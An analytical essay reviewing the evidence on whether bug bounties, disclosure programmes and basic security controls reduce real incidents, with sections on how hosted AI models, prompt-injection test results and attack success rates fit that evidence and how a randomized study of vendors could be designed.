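People who sell security programmes sometimes overlook what must happen for a bug report to prevent an incident. HackerOne's *Reducing Risk With a Bug Bounty Program* compares the fine of about $230 million planned for British Airways after a data breach with the $5,000 to $10,000 that a bounty hunter might earn for reporting the kind of vulnerability involved. The comparison assumes that a hunter would have found the vulnerability before the attackers did and that the airline would have fixed it in time. The vulnerability was apparently in another company's code, which a bounty run by the airline might not have covered.

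### What insurance claims show about security controls

Insurers have some of the best data on incidents, because a claim normally means that a company lost money. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, that compared organisations' security measures with the incidents they suffered. All 18 used data from systems that real attackers could reach.

The size of an organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to break into, predicted incidents best, followed by how quickly the organisation installed security updates. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, companies that hadn't hardened their systems (for instance, by closing connections they didn't need) were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as those that had. The next highest figure in Marsh's study was 2.92, for companies without tight control of administrators' accounts.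 The insurer Coalition found that the odds of a claim were 3.69 times as high for companies running software its maker no longer supported.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of each control by itself, because Marsh examined the controls one at a time and a company that hardens its systems is likely to be careful in other ways too. In the review, for example, companies with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69 per cent of ransomware cases, compared with 81 per cent for companies without it. A second proof of identity at login does not help a company recover its files, so Woods and Seymour suggest that these companies were better prepared overall.

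The review also found that how well an organisation carries out a control matters more than whether it has one. A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99 per cent. But when Marsh tested 11 controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest link with fewer claims. Part of the gap could be explained by organisations using it on only some accounts or systems, and part by more skilled attackers targeting Marsh's large clients. LiteLLM's second compromise is an example of a control that existed but wasn't working, because the company had relaxed its rule on approving releases that week.

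Woods and Seymour report no result for disclosure programmes, bug bounties or penetration tests. The closest is an IBM finding that building security into software development was associated with the largest reduction in the cost of a breach, but this doesn't measure how often breaches happen. The gap isn't explained by researchers' tendency to study whatever they can measure from outside, which Woods and Seymour warn about, because disclosure policies are public. Piao and colleagues searched the web to find out whether hundreds of vendors had one, and an insurer could add the same information to its claims data quite cheaply.

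The firm wants to know whether a vendor's work makes a product safer for its customers, but these studies mostly examine how organisations protect their own networks.

### Separating cause from timing

Companies often tighten their security after an attack, so a simple comparison can make precautions look harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues encountered this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which analysed 993 firms from an official survey of Israeli firms conducted in 2020 and 2021. The firms reported which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had had to handle an attack in the past 12 months. In an ordinary regression, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident.

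They dealt with this by using an instrumental variable. This is something that affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with whether it suffers an incident. In June 2017 the Israeli government had published detailed security guidance. All 993 firms knew about it, but only 384 said they had fully implemented it. The method then works in three steps:

- The firms that fully implemented the guidance took 15.8 precautions on average, and the others took 14.7, a difference of 1.1.
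- Of the firms that implemented it, 42 per cent had an incident, compared with 49 per cent of the others, a difference of 7 percentage points.
- If the extra precautions caused the whole difference, each one reduced the chance of an incident by about 7/1.1, or roughly 6 points.

After adjusting for firms' size, industry and internet use, Gandal and colleagues estimated that each precaution reduced the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the firms at highest risk, they estimated that taking all six basic precautions (strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption) reduced the chance from 80 to 42 per cent.

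The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5. The method also assumes that the guidance affects incidents only through the precautions in the survey. A firm that follows 140 pages of official advice may also have more careful staff, in which case the estimated benefit of the precautions would include the effect of that care. Gandal and colleagues note that some firms may have followed the guidance only after an attack, which would lead the method to understate the benefit.

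The study's definition of an incident included failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm. The study is still better evidence than the simple comparisons it corrects. It supports basic security in general but doesn't isolate the effect of any single measure, and none of the six basic precautions is a channel for outside reports.

### Whether bounties find flaws that attackers would use

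Studies of bug bounties have the most data on the first step, finding flaws. A bounty would add little if outsiders only found what a vendor's staff would have found anyway. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, compared outsiders with staff using 25,358 valid reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 about Firefox.

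Outsiders made almost half of the Chromium reports. They most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released, while insiders most often reported code that reads or writes beyond its allotted memory. About 79 per cent of outsiders' reports concerned releases that ordinary people use, compared with 50 per cent of insiders'. This is good evidence that the bounty added to the work of Google's own staff.

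Researchers can't observe whether attackers would have found the same flaws, so Atefi and colleagues counted how often a second person independently reported a known flaw. This happened to 8.6 per cent of flaws in Chromium's public releases and 9.3 per cent in Firefox's. The true chance of rediscovery may be higher, because people can't report a flaw that has been fixed, and duplicate reports usually earn nothing. The data also end in 2022, before AI made it much easier to search code for vulnerabilities.

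Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. These differed from the flaws that bounty hunters reported. In Firefox, for example, 62.5 per cent of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8 per cent of those reported by outsiders. Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties should steer hunters towards the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit.

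That advice is sensible, but the difference doesn't prove that bounty hunters look in the wrong places. Once a hunter reports a flaw and the vendor fixes it, attackers can't use it against updated browsers. If hunters found every flaw of one kind first, only other kinds would be exploited, and a successful bounty programme would seem to be finding the wrong flaws. The counts are also sensitive to the search method. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Chromium research, used a different search and found 170 exploited vulnerabilities, more than four times as many.

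Higher rewards seem to bring in more serious reports. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for vulnerabilities in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. Most of these researchers work at Google, which gave them access to data outsiders don't have.

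| Vulnerabilities reported per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | Up 55% |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | Up 211% |

After Google raised the rewards in one of its bug bounty programmes, the total number of vulnerabilities reported rose by about 37 per cent, but tests of whether the higher rewards caused this rise were inconclusive. The evidence for an effect was strongest for the most sensitive systems, where rewards had risen most. Two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards showed no significant change, which makes a general rise in bug hunting a less likely explanation. The number of new participants hardly changed, but a few of them were very productive.

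The findings of Wang and colleagues give other companies that raise their rewards, as OpenAI has done, some reason to expect more serious reports, though automated reports have become a much bigger problem since 2024. The study didn't measure whether the extra reports led to fewer attacks. They may have prevented a lot of harm if attackers were close to finding the same vulnerabilities, but may have made little difference if the software still has hundreds of others.

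A bounty can also reduce the work that in-house contributors do. *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions* examines what happened when the Internet Bug Bounty began paying outsiders. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a new policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. In-house contributors reported fewer bugs after the bounty began, and they also suggested fewer improvements, for which the bounty paid nothing. The study attributes this to competition from outsiders and to fewer chances for in-house contributors to learn from one task while doing another.

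The number of bounty reports therefore overstates what a bounty adds. If outsiders report 30 flaws and the vendor's staff report 10 fewer than before, the net gain is 20. A vendor can limit the drop in staff reports by giving staff time and targets for their own testing. A buyer can ask whether the vendor's internal testing budget rose or fell after the bounty opened.

### Whether breaches fall after a company starts a bounty

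*Does the Outsider Help?* examines data breaches, the outcome that matters to customers. It found that companies had more breaches after adopting a bug bounty, except for highly risk-averse companies, which had fewer. Bounties attract malicious hackers as well as helpful ones, according to the study. Its abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

A bounty could plausibly cause breaches if it drew attention to a system that the company couldn't repair quickly. The rise has two other possible explanations. One is selection, because companies may start a bounty when they are growing fast, have just had a scare or hold data that attackers want. Such companies might have had more breaches even without a bounty. In the Israeli survey, precautions were associated with more incidents until the researchers corrected for timing, which shows how strong this kind of effect can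 be.

The other explanation is better detection. Suppose a company suffers 20 intrusions a year and notices a fifth of them, so it records four. It then starts a programme that reduces intrusions to 12 and improves its monitoring enough to notice half of them, so it records six. Its public record shows 50 per cent more intrusions, although the actual number has fallen by 40 per cent.

The result for risk-averse companies is similarly ambiguous. These companies may more quickly fix the flaws that outsiders report, which would fit the finding that how a company carries out a control matters more than having it. They may also be cautious in other ways that prevent breaches independently of the bounty.

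Other comparisons favour bounties but have the same weakness. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) mentions that major breaches at companies with bounties fell from nine in 2019 to eight during the COVID-19 pandemic, while those at companies without bounties rose from 71 to 97. These raw counts are not adjusted for company size or industry, and a change from nine to eight could easily be chance. Guidewire's *The Curious Case of Hacker Bug Bounties* reports that companies with disclosure or bounty programmes tended to look less risky in the company's own data, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have such programmes.

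Zhou and Hui's main contribution is a mathematical model in which a company and several kinds of hacker race to find one vulnerability. A bounty pays some hackers to report the vulnerability when they might otherwise have exploited it, and it adds outside effort to the company's own. Overall security improves in the model, but the remaining attackers may work harder. The model does not estimate how often bounties improve security or provoke attackers. Zhou and Hui write that earlier research on bounties had not assessed how they affect the security of systems.

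The best evidence that paying for reports reduces attacks comes from a different arrangement, in which brokers buy vulnerabilities from researchers and sell early warnings to subscribers. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) used two years of security alerts to compare vulnerabilities that became public through such brokers with others. The brokers' vulnerabilities were as likely to be attacked eventually, but the attacks came later and set off fewer alerts. In the version published in 2012, Ransbotham and colleagues also reported a lower risk of exploitation.

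Both versions of the study found fewer attacks, but they differ on whether attackers were less likely to use a vulnerability at all, so that result may depend on how the researchers analysed the data. Brokers may also buy vulnerabilities that are harder to exploit. The study is useful because it counts attacks rather than reports, but a broker with paying subscribers differs from a vendor's own bounty programme.

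### What publication does to attacks

Disclosure programmes also affect when attackers learn about a vulnerability. Mitra and Ransbotham, in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared vulnerabilities that researchers revealed to everyone at once with those they revealed to a limited group. Full disclosure brought attacks earlier and spread them to more targets, but the total number of attacks didn't change. The effect was larger when many other vulnerabilities came out at the same time, perhaps because security staff were busy.

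*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* reaches a similar conclusion using alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Attacks spread sooner and slightly further after immediate disclosure, though their total volume was slightly lower. Both results support the usual practice of keeping a vulnerability private while the vendor works on it. They are less helpful for deciding whether a company should have a disclosure programme at all, because they compare ways of publishing vulnerabilities.

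None of these studies follows the same flaws through all four steps. Each covers part of the route:

| Step | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the flaw | Atefi and colleagues on what outsiders add, and Wang and colleagues on rewards | Whether attackers would have found it |
| The vendor fixes it | Repair times, which averaged 81 days for Chromium's public releases | Whether the fix came before an attack |
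| The fix reaches customers | The insurance studies of updates in Woods and Seymour | How far the results apply to hosted products |
| An attack fails | Alerts in Ransbotham and colleagues, and breaches in *Does the Outsider Help?* | Whether the programme caused the difference |

### How hosting changes the evidence on patching

Much disclosure research assumes that customers install their own updates. *Network Security*, an economic analysis of disclosure policy, starts from the problem that an update protects only the customers who install it, while the announcement helps attackers attack the rest. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) notes that compulsory disclosure could therefore reduce attacks if most users install updates and increase them if most don't.

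A hosted assistant largely avoids this problem because the vendor changes its own servers, and every customer gets the fix at about the same time. If the vendor waits until then to publish an advisory, no customers are still running the old version, so the usual argument against publishing is much weaker for faults that the vendor has fully repaired on its servers.

Hosting also makes the vendor's speed more important, because customers have nothing to install. Suppose a vendor takes 20 days to write a fix and customers take another 40 days, on average, to install it. Halving the vendor's time reduces total exposure from 60 days to 50, or by 17 per cent. If the product is hosted, the same improvement reduces exposure from 20 days to 10, or by half. Applying the insurance studies' results to a vendor's repair times is a reasonable inference, but the studies measured how quickly customers installed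 updates.

Evidence from email services fits this reasoning. Woods and Seymour cite figures from the insurer At-Bay, in which 0.19 per cent of companies running Microsoft's email software on their own servers made a claim, compared with 0.14 per cent of those using Microsoft's hosted service and 0.07 per cent of those using Google's. Companies that moved to a hosted service may have differed in other ways, and IBM found that moving to the cloud was associated with more expensive breaches. Claim rates also differed more between the two hosted services than between Microsoft's hosted and self-run email, so the choice of vendor may matter as much as hosting.

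AI products don't always get the full benefit of central updates. Coding agents often run on a customer's own computers, and customers who had pinned an old version of the GitHub agents stayed exposed after the vendors changed the software. A repair to a model may reach every customer immediately but only make an attack succeed less often. Central updates can also expose all of a vendor's customers on the same day if the vendor switches to a model that is easier to attack.

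A vendor can reduce its own attack surface, but the buying firm decides which folders the assistant can open and whether it can send messages. Removing a permission that nobody needs is similar to closing an unused network connection, which did very well in Marsh's data. Limiting the assistant's permissions therefore looks promising, though Marsh's study covered company networks and didn't test such limits.

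### Fewer successful test attacks and fewer incidents

None of the studies above compares AI vendors that test their products, pay for vulnerability reports or hold certificates with those that don't. Their evidence comes from browsers, company networks, ordinary software and general security surveys. The closest evidence AI vendors offer is a falling attack success rate, which measures the share of attempted attacks that succeed rather than the number of incidents.

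The number of incidents also depends on how many people attack the product, what they can reach and whether the customer's settings stop them. Suppose attackers send 1,000 hostile emails to an assistant's users in one year, and 1 per cent, or ten, succeed. The next year the vendor reduces the success rate to 0.1 per cent, but the product has become popular and attackers send 20,000 emails, so 20 succeed. The vendor's work was still valuable, because 200 would have succeeded at the old rate.

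A change in the number of incidents isn't proof that testing worked or failed. Incidents might fall because attackers moved to another product or customers switched off automatic sending. Intruders could also take customers' data through stolen tokens, as happened with Drift, even while a vendor improved its model's resistance to prompt injection. The vendor's prompt injection results would be accurate, but its customers would be no better protected against that kind of theft.

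The effect of a programme is harder to measure when incidents are rare. Microsoft knew of no customers who had been victims of EchoLeak, so fixing it couldn't reduce the number of recorded incidents, which was already zero. The fix may have prevented a very large theft a month later, or no attacker may ever have found the vulnerability. A buyer who gave vendors credit only for a visible fall in incidents would ignore some of the most useful repairs.

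Insurers are well placed to improve on this. According to Help Net Security, At-Bay's 2026 report draws on claims from more than 100,000 policy years (one policy year is one customer insured for one year) and shows that claims became 7 per cent more frequent. Totals like these can't show whether AI vendors' programmes work, but the underlying claims could help if the insurer also recorded which AI products each customer used, what those products could access and how their vendors handled testing and vulnerability reports. Claims would still miss thefts that nobody noticed and losses too small to claim for.

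### A study that could answer the question

The most convincing study would assign programmes to vendors at random. Researchers could recruit companies that sell similar hosted assistants and have neither adaptive testing nor a working channel for reports. Half would immediately get money and expert help to set up both, and the rest would get the same help 18 months later. If the researchers learned of a serious flaw in a product from either group, they would tell its vendor at once.

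Random assignment deals with selection, because the vendors that start early would not be the ones that were already more careful or more worried. Both groups would also need identical monitoring from the first day, to deal with differences in detection. Customers could place bait like Dragos's in their accounts, so that an attempt to use a fake password would reveal a theft the vendor had missed. Investigators who didn't know which group a vendor was in would then decide what counted as an incident.

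The researchers should also count incidents that the programme couldn't affect, such as an employee typing a password into a fake login page for an unrelated service. If these fell as much as other incidents in the first group, its customers might simply be reporting less. For each vendor, they should also record the flaws found, the time taken to repair them, the success rate on retesting and the date customers got the fix. If incidents didn't fall, these records would help explain why.

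Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 1 per cent of customers have an incident through their assistant each year, and the programme halves that to 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of customers needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.005, so each group needs about 4,700 customers. But one vulnerability could expose all of a vendor's customers, so their outcomes may be correlated. If each vendor contributed 50 customers and the correlation within each vendor was a modest 0.05, the requirement would rise by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 16,000 customers and more than 320 vendors per group. The two groups together would need over twice as many vendors as Piao and colleagues' survey included.

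A smaller study could measure an outcome that happens more often. With permission, researchers could send the same new, harmless test attacks to real customers' accounts in both groups and count how many caused a forbidden action. The results would reflect the vendor's filters and the customers' own settings, so they would be closer to real use than laboratory results, but they wouldn't show how often criminals attack.

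Some vendors would refuse the offer of a programme, and others would start one without it. The researchers could then use the random offer as an instrumental variable, much as Gandal and colleagues used the government guidance. Suppose 60 per cent of vendors that receive the offer run a programme, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, and vendors that receive the offer have two fewer incidents per 1,000 customers. If the offer affects incidents only through the programme, the programme prevents 2/0.4, or five, incidents per 1,000 customers at the vendors that adopted it because of the offer. A lottery is a better instrument than a firm's own decision to follow guidance, because its result doesn't depend on how careful the firm is.

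The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may provide a cheaper test. Its rules on testing and disclosure will apply to assistants with a desktop or phone app but generally not to browser-only ones, so researchers could compare how incident rates change in the two groups when the rules take effect in December 2027. Many vendors will prepare before the deadline, which would make the change look smaller. The Act's reporting duties will also make incidents in covered products more visible, so researchers would need to measure incidents the same way in both groups, using insurance claims or planted bait.
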